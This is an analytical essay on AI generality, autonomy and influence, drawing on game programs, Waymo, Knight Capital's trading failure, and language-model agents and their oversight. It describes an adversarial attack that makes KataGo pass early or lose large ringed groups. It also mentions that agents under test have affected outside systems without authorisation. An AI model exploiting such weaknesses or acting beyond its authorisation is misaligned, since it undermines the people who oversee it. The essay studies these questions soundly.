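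AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to look ahead, because it had to work out what each move would do to the board. MuZero learned a substitute for those rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions. The first turns the current board or screen into an internal state. The second uses that state and a possible action to predict the next state and any points scored. The third predicts which actions are promising and how well the game will turn out. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to accurate predictions.

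MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games by beating the previous best method in 42 of them, though this does not mean it mastered all 57. Looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, and searching beyond about 100 imagined lines improved play very little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the learned model may have been less accurate for Atari.

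| Program | Human games to learn from | Hand-engineered features | Rules for looking ahead | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | 30 million moves | Some | Supplied | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | None | None, though it used the board's symmetries | Supplied | Go |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | None | None | Supplied | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero, 2019 | None | None | Learned | Go, chess, shogi; tested on 57 Atari games |

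### A broad method that produces narrow players

Judging by the table, generality rose steeply in four years. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both "general *and* strong". In its announcement, DeepMind likewise called it "a single system" that taught itself three games.

But it was a single system only in the sense that the same method produced all three players. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy that plays chess can't play Go. The copies also take different inputs, in formats that people worked out from each game's rules. The Go network receives the board as a stack of 17 grids, the chess network as 119 and the shogi network as 362. So although the method became more general, each finished player stayed about as narrow as AlphaGo. AlphaZero is also narrow by Goertzel's test,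 because a person has to set the program up again, and a computer has to retrain it, before it can play a new game.

The programs became more autonomous in learning but not in acting. Human input to training fell at each step, and AlphaGo Zero trained for days without human intervention. But AlphaGo, the version that relied most on people during training, already chose every move of a match without asking for approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that people started and ended its games, dealt with technical faults and made sure it followed tournament protocol. In Seoul, a team member even placed its stones on the board. MuZero learned with far less help but had no more freedom to act than AlphaGo.

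The finished players also stopped adapting, because developers usually fix such a program's parameters after training and then release it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an opponent can exploit this. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, which had learned in much the same way as AlphaZero.

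The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo played with little search, and the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule. They then repeated the attack and got a second adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captures the whole group. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Human experts learned to copy its method without a computer's help.

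A professional who lost a group this way would probably be wary of rings in the next game, but the fixed copy of KataGo doesn't learn between games. This lack of learning after release can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack.

Developers have reasons to stop a program from learning once it is in use. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built industrial controllers that adjusted themselves as they ran. Some worked well for a long time and then suddenly began to oscillate, a fault called bursting. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that a quiet period gave such a controller too little information, so its estimates drifted until it lost control of the machinery. The oscillations then supplied enough information for it to recover. A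 program that no longer changes will at least behave as it did in testing. This matters a lot for a system that works unsupervised, so adaptability and autonomy can conflict.

### How the game programs came to matter outside games

In its original form, AlphaGo could directly affect only the result of a game. Professionals studied its moves and changed their ideas about Go, and chess players later did the same with AlphaZero's. But a lost game harmed nobody, so DeepMind could let AlphaGo Zero play 29 million games without supervision.

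The descendants of these programs have had more practical effects. New versions of AlphaZero found faster ways to sort data and multiply matrices, which computers now use "trillions of times a day", according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*. MuZero helps to compress YouTube videos.

This large increase in influence didn't depend on any single program becoming broad. A version of AlphaZero that looks for sorting algorithms has a job as specialised as playing chess. Its results matter because so much other software uses sorting, and because engineers added them to that software. The generality of the *method* did help, since it let DeepMind apply a game-playing system to useful problems, but people chose those problems and decided where to use the results.

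### Driverless cars and the conditions they work in

Driving is a harder test than Go of whether a narrow system can work without supervision. In Go, the whole board is visible and the rules never change, whereas on a road a cyclist may swerve, a traffic light may fail, and no one can undo a collision.

SAE International's scale, the model for the Levels of AGI, divides driving automation into six levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapt it for AI agents in general, summarise them roughly as follows:

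| Level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | None of the driving | Drives |
| 1: Driver assistance | One function, such as keeping a set distance from the car ahead | Drives |
| 2: Partial | Several functions together, such as steering and speed | Stays engaged throughout |
| 3: Conditional | All the driving under certain conditions | Must be ready to take over |
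| 4: High | All the driving under specific conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5: Full | All the driving under all conditions | Nothing |

The biggest practical change comes between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 a person has to be able to take control, so the passenger can't sleep and the car can't travel empty. At Level 4 the car has to handle problems itself, if necessary by stopping somewhere safe.

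Engineers call the "specific conditions" the *operational design domain*. It covers the places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day for which a company has designed its system. One company might approve its cars for one city's streets at up to 45 miles an hour, but not in snow. The car isn't supposed to drive itself outside that domain.

Level 5 has no such limits. A Level 4 car might drive just as well as a Level 5 car on the streets where both operate, and the only difference would be that the Level 5 car could also drive elsewhere. The last step on this scale of autonomy is therefore a step in breadth. Narrowness also makes this kind of autonomy easier to achieve, since engineers can reach Level 4 much sooner than Level 5 by leaving out the hard cases.

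Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates taxis at Level 4. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The cars choose their routes, give way, change lanes and avoid obstacles with nobody in the driver's seat, but they can do almost nothing else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo higher than AlphaGo for autonomy and effect on its surroundings, but only slightly higher for generality.

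In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company was assessing its own product, and the result depends on how well the researchers matched human driving to the streets that Waymo uses. But the difference is large enough that small errors in the comparison would be unlikely to account for it. The distance is too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers might well have had none over that distance.

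A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. Wang and colleagues drew this lesson from KataGo, which was stronger than any professional but lost most games in which its opponent used one particular trick. Similarly, in late 2025 Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and the company issued a software recall that December. An error in shared software can affect every car that runs it, whereas a human driver who misunderstands a rule endangers only the people on one route.

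### What the remote staff do

When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, such as confusing roadworks, it can send a question to a person in a remote centre, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. The company says that its staff don't steer the cars remotely and that the car's software decides what to do with the advice.

This differs from ordinary supervision because no one approves each turn. It is more like an employee who works independently but occasionally calls the office for advice. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to require this ability to ask for help.

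However, the arrangement depends on the cars calling for help only occasionally. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. So many asked at once that answers came slowly, and some cars stood still and added to the traffic jams. Waymo temporarily suspended the service. Although each car could drive for hours without help, the fleet needed enough people to answer when many cars met the same problem at once.

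With that qualification, Waymo is strong evidence that autonomy doesn't require generality. The cars operate for long periods in complicated public surroundings, which is compatible with only the weaker version of the enabling reading. A city is a broad environment and driving combines many skills, but those skills serve one kind of task, and none of them would let the car book a hotel or explain a contract.

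The cars reached this point because Waymo could mark out a domain and check performance inside it. The company can list the streets, simulate unusual events, drive with a safety driver first, count crashes and withdraw the service when conditions change. Doing the same for an assistant that might receive any request would be much harder. Slowing down and stopping is also usually a tolerable response when a car cannot interpret a situation, although the San Francisco power cut shows that it can cause problems when hundreds of cars do it together.

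### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading program had hardly any intelligence. It belonged to Knight Capital, an American firm that bought and sold shares for other brokers' customers, and it split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It followed fixed rules, and many people wouldn't call it AI.

On 1 August 2012 Knight began using new code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, later found that a technician had copied it to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function the firm had stopped using years before, and the new orders switched it on. That function no longer stopped sending orders when it had bought or sold enough. While handling 212 orders from customers, the system made more than four million trades. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven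 servers where it was working properly.

By the time they stopped the program, Knight held several billion dollars' worth of unintended positions. Closing them brought the loss to more than $460 million. The firm needed rescue financing within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

Most of the five properties were close to zero in Knight's trading program. It could do only one task, which it did badly that morning, and it learned nothing. Its influence came from being connected to the stock exchanges and trading with Knight's money. Williams and Yampolskiy write that the harm current AI can do "is limited to power that we put directly in their control". In Knight's case that power was enough to ruin the company. A far more capable program that only *recommended* trades to a human dealer would have given a lot of bad advice, but the dealer would probably have become suspicious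 long before it had made four million recommendations.

Knight's program also had a great deal of autonomy in what it was allowed to do. The regulator faulted the firm for lacking adequate controls where orders left its systems, such as a limit that would have blocked further orders once they exceeded what the firm could afford. The program's task was easier to bound than driving, since a few lines of code could have compared the number of shares bought with the number ordered, or stopped all trading after a certain loss. The program was free to keep trading because nobody had put an effective check of this kind in place.

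The accident shows that a system can have very large influence with almost no generality, which is a problem for the view that the two rise together. But a single accident can't show how narrow systems usually behave.

### Autonomy that stays in one domain

Defenders of the continuum have a good reply, which is that narrow systems have no freedom to move between tasks. AlphaZero needed new training for each game. Waymo's software drives autonomously in Phoenix, but that autonomy doesn't help with any task outside driving, and the software will never take up share trading because an opportunity arises. People who say that autonomy grows with generality may mean this freedom to move between tasks, including tasks that nobody foresaw.

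Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that highly specialised agents may cause serious problems in their own areas but are unlikely to have systemic effects across several sectors. General-purpose agents could carry risks from one area into another, or behave unexpectedly when someone uses them for a purpose their makers hadn't considered. A regulator can write rules for taxis, but it is harder to know which rules an agent needs if it might both do accounts and order chemicals.

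The reply is right about autonomy. People give each narrow system its autonomy separately, after building it for a domain and, if they are careful, testing it there. A general system that could work unsupervised on unfamiliar tasks would skip much of that process, and narrow systems provide no evidence about whether it could do so safely. But the reply also changes the original claim. If "more autonomy" means autonomy in more domains, it rises with generality almost by definition, and the claim loses most of its content.

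The reply is weaker for influence, because a system's effects can spread beyond the domain in which it is skilled. The Flash Crash grew out of trading programs reacting to one another, and none of them needed any ability outside its own market. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in 1984. According to Perrow, serious accidents become unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend so closely on one another that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. This doesn't depend on how broad any single part's abilities are. A narrow program that controls a power grid could disrupt hospitals, trains and banks in the same hour, even if it can only balance electricity.

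## One kind of model as chatbot and as agent: how language models gained autonomy

Waymo's cars and Knight's trading program could act on their own, but only in one domain. By 2023, large language models could discuss almost any subject, but all they did was write. Developers have since built the same kind of model into agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions and observe the results as they go. Language models are therefore an unusually good test of the continuum, because a company can offer the same model as a chatbot and as an agent, with the same knowledge but very different autonomy.

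### Breadth from predicting text

A language model learns by guessing how a text continues. Training software shows it part of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the token that really came next more probable. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training reduces the quantity

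$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero, and the penalty grows as that probability shrinks.

Language models can do many kinds of task because the text they learn to predict is so varied. Knowing how to multiply helps in predicting what follows "17 × 6 =". Predicting the next line of a computer program takes some knowledge of programming, and predicting how a character in a novel will answer an insult takes some idea of how people take offence. Developers don't have to set up each of these tasks separately, as DeepMind did with chess, shogi and Go, because the training text includes them all.

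A language model does not act while it is learning to predict text. AlphaZero's moves in training changed the positions it faced next and, eventually, who won, whereas a language model's guess affects neither the current passage nor the one that follows. The model may process thousands of accounts of people booking flights, and become good at writing such accounts, without ever attempting a booking and receiving the result.

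Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it answers a question instead of, say, continuing with more questions. A chatbot is such a model plus a simple program that passes on the user's message and displays the reply. After replying, the model does nothing until the next message. Its weights normally stay fixed after release, so the conversation doesn't change them. It affects the world mostly through people who act on its answers, such as a patient who changes a dose or a programmer who pastes in some code. With enough readers, its influence can be large, but each answer takes effect only if a person acts on it.

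A language model can learn within a session while its weights stay fixed, but it loses what it learned once the prompt is gone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, showed this kind of learning in arithmetic. GPT-3 added two three-digit numbers correctly about 34 per cent of the time when given only the question, and about 80 per cent of the time when the prompt also included worked examples.

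### The claims of 2023

GPT-4 could do enough different things well that some researchers started using the term AGI. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of it on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. They also gave it tasks that were unlikely to have been in its training data, such as drawing a unicorn in a computer language meant for technical diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI. A few months later, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further. They expected people to look back on the models of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI, much as we now regard ENIAC, built in the 1940s, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

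Later models are far more capable than the ones these arguments described, but it still matters that neither argument depended on autonomy. Bubeck and colleagues listed poor planning and the lack of long-term memory among GPT-4's weaknesses, and left agency for future work. If their conclusion was right, GPT-4 was a somewhat general intelligence that did nothing until someone typed a prompt. That would count against the definitional reading and rule out the idea that breadth alone produces autonomy.

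The Microsoft team also found that when they described a search engine or a calculator to GPT-4 in the prompt, it would issue calls to the tool at sensible moments and then use the results.

### What a scaffold adds

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that turns such requests into actions. Suppose a hotel's website rejects bookings for 29 February, and the owner asks an agent to find and fix the fault. The scaffold supplies four things the model lacks.

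**Tools.** The scaffold first gives the model a written list of commands it may use, such as commands to search the website's files, edit a file, or test whether the site works. The model can't run these itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format. The scaffold, which is ordinary software, recognises the format and runs the command.

**A loop.** The model asks to search for code that handles dates. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. Now the model can see a function that always gives February 28 days, so it asks to edit it. Then it asks to run the tests. One fails, the error message goes into the text, and the model proposes a correction. This continues until the model writes a reply that contains no command. In symbols, if $h_t$ is everything in the text at step $t$, then

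$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action the model writes and $o_t$ is what the scaffold reports back. The distribution $p_\theta$ is the same kind of object as in training, a prediction of what text comes next. It picks actions only because the scaffold treats some of the text as commands.

**Memory.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job will exceed that limit. Scaffolds therefore summarise earlier steps, or let the model save notes to a file and open them later. These notes can outlast the session, so an agent that records that its owner wants a backup before any edit can still follow that rule next month. A system can thus keep adapting after release without any change to its weights, provided it looks up the right note at the right time.

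**Permissions.** Finally, the scaffold controls which of the model's requests go through. It might run searches immediately, hold every edit until the owner clicks "approve", and block anything that touches the payment records. If the owner stops requiring approval for edits, the agent immediately becomes far more autonomous, even though the model and its proposed edits are the same.

So a good part of the autonomy comes from engineering, but the model still has to be good enough for the loop to make progress, because errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a 100-step job only about 37 per cent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Being able to notice and fix mistakes helps even more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete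 Long Software Tasks*, a METR study of models up to OpenAI's o3, attributes the increase in the length of tasks models can finish mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

None of these is quite the same as breadth, since a model could become more reliable at editing files without learning about any new subject. Developers also now supplement text prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. The model inside a 2026 agent has therefore had a lot of practice at acting. We would expect this if generality enabled autonomy but was not enough for it. Knowledge of programming languages, error messages and hotel bookings makes the loop useful, but developers had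 to build the loop and then train the model to do well in it.

### One request, five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use a worked example to show how far an agent's autonomy can vary without any change to the model. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision.

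Their imaginary agent uses a model that can operate a computer through the screen about as well as one OpenAI released in 2025. It can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares an ordinary computer with its user. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Feng and colleagues keep all this fixed and change only the user's role.

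| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked, completes lines of code | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Edits the plan and the results, takes over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, but asks which literature to explore and checks its references with the user | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
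| 4 | Approver | Chooses sources, data and format; asks only for log-in details, access keys and confirmation | Approves or rejects, and clears obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

(The names describe the user, whereas in the Levels of AGI chart they describe the AI, so a "consultant" here is a person whom the agent consults.)

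Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends heavily on tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may have high autonomy if it does sums in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has dozens of tools but checks each step with its user has more agency and less autonomy. Knight's trading program was similar to the calculator agent, but it was connected to the stock exchanges.

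The example only sketches the five agents, and nobody built them or compared their reports. It shows that one model could operate at any of the levels, which is enough to refute the view that a model's ability fixes its autonomy. The results might not be equally good, since a weak model at Level 5 would presumably work independently but produce a bad report. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy.

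They also point out that the lower levels demand ability too. At Level 3, the agent has to choose questions its user is well placed to answer and ask them at the right time. At Level 4, it has to identify which actions are important enough to need approval. A more capable model might therefore make a better supervised agent, so gains in ability need not lead to more autonomy, even if every gain in autonomy required a gain in ability.

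The levels are less distinct in practice than in the table. A user who has approved forty harmless actions may approve the forty-first without reading it, and a Level 4 agent then behaves much like one at Level 5. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents that try to earn money, where one succeeds alone and the other needs a single click. A safety test that only measures whether an agent can succeed unaided would rate the second as safer, although the risks are nearly the same.

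Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by giving it a set of tasks with no help at first, then letting a person become more involved in each round until the agent passes. The level depends on how little help the agent needed to pass. The result would be useful to know, but the test again mixes the two senses of autonomy. An agent might fail the first round because it can't do the work, or because its developer told it to wait for approval that never came, and the score would be the same. Feng and colleagues would also have an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment, even if the model stayed the same.

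### Time horizons: how long a task can a model finish?

The most widely cited measure of ability alone is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

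METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then puts a model in a scaffold and lets it try each task six times. Longer tasks are usually harder for models as well, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. One way of writing it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

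In METR's latest figures, from November 2026, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR needed the new tasks because its older set could no longer measure the best models properly. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

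The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time that an agent can run by itself. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't measure how much an agent is allowed to do without approval, because METR's agents work in a test environment where no one needs to approve anything.

The horizon is much shorter at success rates above 50 per cent. In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the same ratio of about 5.5 applied to a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours, the 80 per cent horizon would be about five hours, but this is a rough guess because the curve may have a different slope on the new tasks. Putting GPT-5's two figures into the formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't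 publish horizons at that level because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

The stricter figures matter more for autonomy. A program that fixes a fault half the time is useful if the owner tests each fix before using it, but even an 80 per cent success rate is poor if the program changes the live website while the owner sleeps. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore a poor guide to when people can safely stop checking an agent's work.

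The scale itself has problems, which leave any one model's position on the trend less well established than the trend's speed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A small change in the data could also greatly shift a horizon in that range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Allowing for the uncertainty in them changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move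 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The horizon is also a poor guide to generality. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on work that is hard to score, but from a lower level. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

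Results from companies' own work are similar. OpenAI reported in November that, without human help, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They completed 79 per cent of the checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks related to running models. These tasks differ from METR's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that an agent with a horizon of a day or more on tidy problems can have an even chance, or less, of completing a few hours' work in a real laboratory.

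### How much freedom users allow

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the best data on what people let agents do. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's programming agent Claude Code and the actions of agents that other companies build on its models.

Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches between starting work and stopping for any reason, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps if only the models' ability mattered. Anthropic thinks that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product itself was improving.

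By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching for trouble instead. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike supervising an agent, or don't trust it at all, stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

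The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Morris and colleagues expect the higher levels of autonomy to require this kind of help-seeking. Anthropic warns that it doesn't know whether the agent asks at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One of its arguments compares the nearly five-hour horizon that METR estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 with the length of actual turns, which almost never exceeded about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two measures aren't directly comparable, and the comparison is quite weak. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so if agents work several times faster, a five-hour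 task might take one about an hour, which isn't far from 42 minutes. The model would also fail about half the time on tasks of that length, which few users would accept. The smooth rise in turn length between model releases is better evidence, because it suggests that people could have given the existing models longer jobs earlier.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to classify who made each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, with about five for a typical novice and about twelve for a typical expert. Once Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the family of model and several other factors, the difference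 shrank to about 9 per cent more actions for each step up a five-point scale of expertise. This suggests that an agent does somewhat more by itself for someone who can tell it precisely what they want.

Both studies come from a company describing its own product. Most of the evidence concerns programmers and excludes agents that run without a person in the session, whose autonomy could be much higher. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, about 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Those figures depend on Claude's judgements of individual actions, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

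### Will people keep checking?

On the causal reading, people will drop oversight because it is slow and expensive. Evidence from Anthropic offers some support for this. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Waiting for people accounted for 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. A company in that position has an obvious reason to let agents carry on without asking. Anthropic's employees instead built tools to monitor many agents at once.

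Elsewhere, permission seems to have moved the other way. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 per cent allowed agents to make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent, still more than half. A single month is too short to show a trend, and different firms may have answered each time, so the drop could be partly noise. But permission appears to have fallen while the models' ability did not, which anyone who expects permission simply to follow ability has to explain.

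### Personal agents with the keys to people's accounts

The personal agents of 2026 work where mistakes are harder to undo than in programming, where files can be restored. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans, and opened it to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks. A Dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, look up the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

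A chatbot could have drafted a refund request in 2023. The main change since then is that the scaffold gives the model access to more tools and accounts. OpenAI's Dots agents keep working between chats, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, and will soon have their own email addresses. They can sign in to websites through a password manager and make purchases with the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. Meta offers a rival agent called Muse, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes the wider release of Dots as part of that competition. Both agents act through the accounts that users connect, so their influence varies from one customer to the next. A Dot with access to email and a payment card can do much more harm than one with access only to a calendar.

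For purchases, a Dot fits Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver. The rest of its work is harder to place, because their framework starts from a request and a Dot may start from something it noticed. For example, a user may once have asked it to monitor household bills, but not asked for today's search for a cheaper internet provider. Choosing when to act is a kind of autonomy that the five levels don't distinguish.

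Computing costs, as well as caution, have limited this autonomy. Sam Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI began with a small group of subscribers because Dots need a lot of computing power and the company wanted to learn how people would use them. OpenAI credited efficiency improvements for the wider release in December. A chatbot costs almost nothing to run while its user is idle, but an agent that watches bills and apartment listings all day has to keep running. Cheaper computing could therefore make agents more autonomous even if their models became no more general.

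The limits on all these agents work only if the surrounding software enforces them, and during tests, agents have sometimes affected outside systems without authorisation.

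## Four systems rated on four scales: do generality, autonomy and influence rise together?

Game programs, driverless taxis and language-model agents differ in many ways, so scoring them on the same scales makes them easier to compare. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did this in 2025 for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo car. They wanted to help regulators, but because they scored generality, autonomy and influence separately, their scores can also help test whether the three rise together.

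Kasirzadeh and Gabriel began with seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science, the oldest from 1995. The definitions share three features, which are acting without step-by-step control, affecting an environment and pursuing goals. They added a fourth, generality, which only some of the definitions imply. A later version of their paper, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. A Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), explains why asking whether something is an agent isn't enough. One agent may only be able to place stones on a simulated board, while another can make payments, operate a computer or control machinery.

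### Autonomy, goal complexity and generality

Three of the scales run from 0 to 5 as follows, in shortened form:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically; a person directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
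| 2 | Does a range of tasks; a person must stay ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that call on different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Most domains of human thought |
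| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think developers should aim for the top level of the autonomy scale, because full autonomy means nobody can control the system. They would accept it only for a system that is reliably aligned, has very limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a closed environment.

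"All tasks" on this scale seems to mean all of the system's own tasks. A Waymo car reaches level 4 by driving unaided in suitable conditions, because driving is its whole job. To earn the same score, a language model would have to do each of its thousands of possible jobs unaided in some set of circumstances. The scale therefore makes high autonomy easier for narrow systems to reach, which could produce a negative relation between autonomy and generality even if no such relation existed apart from the scoring.

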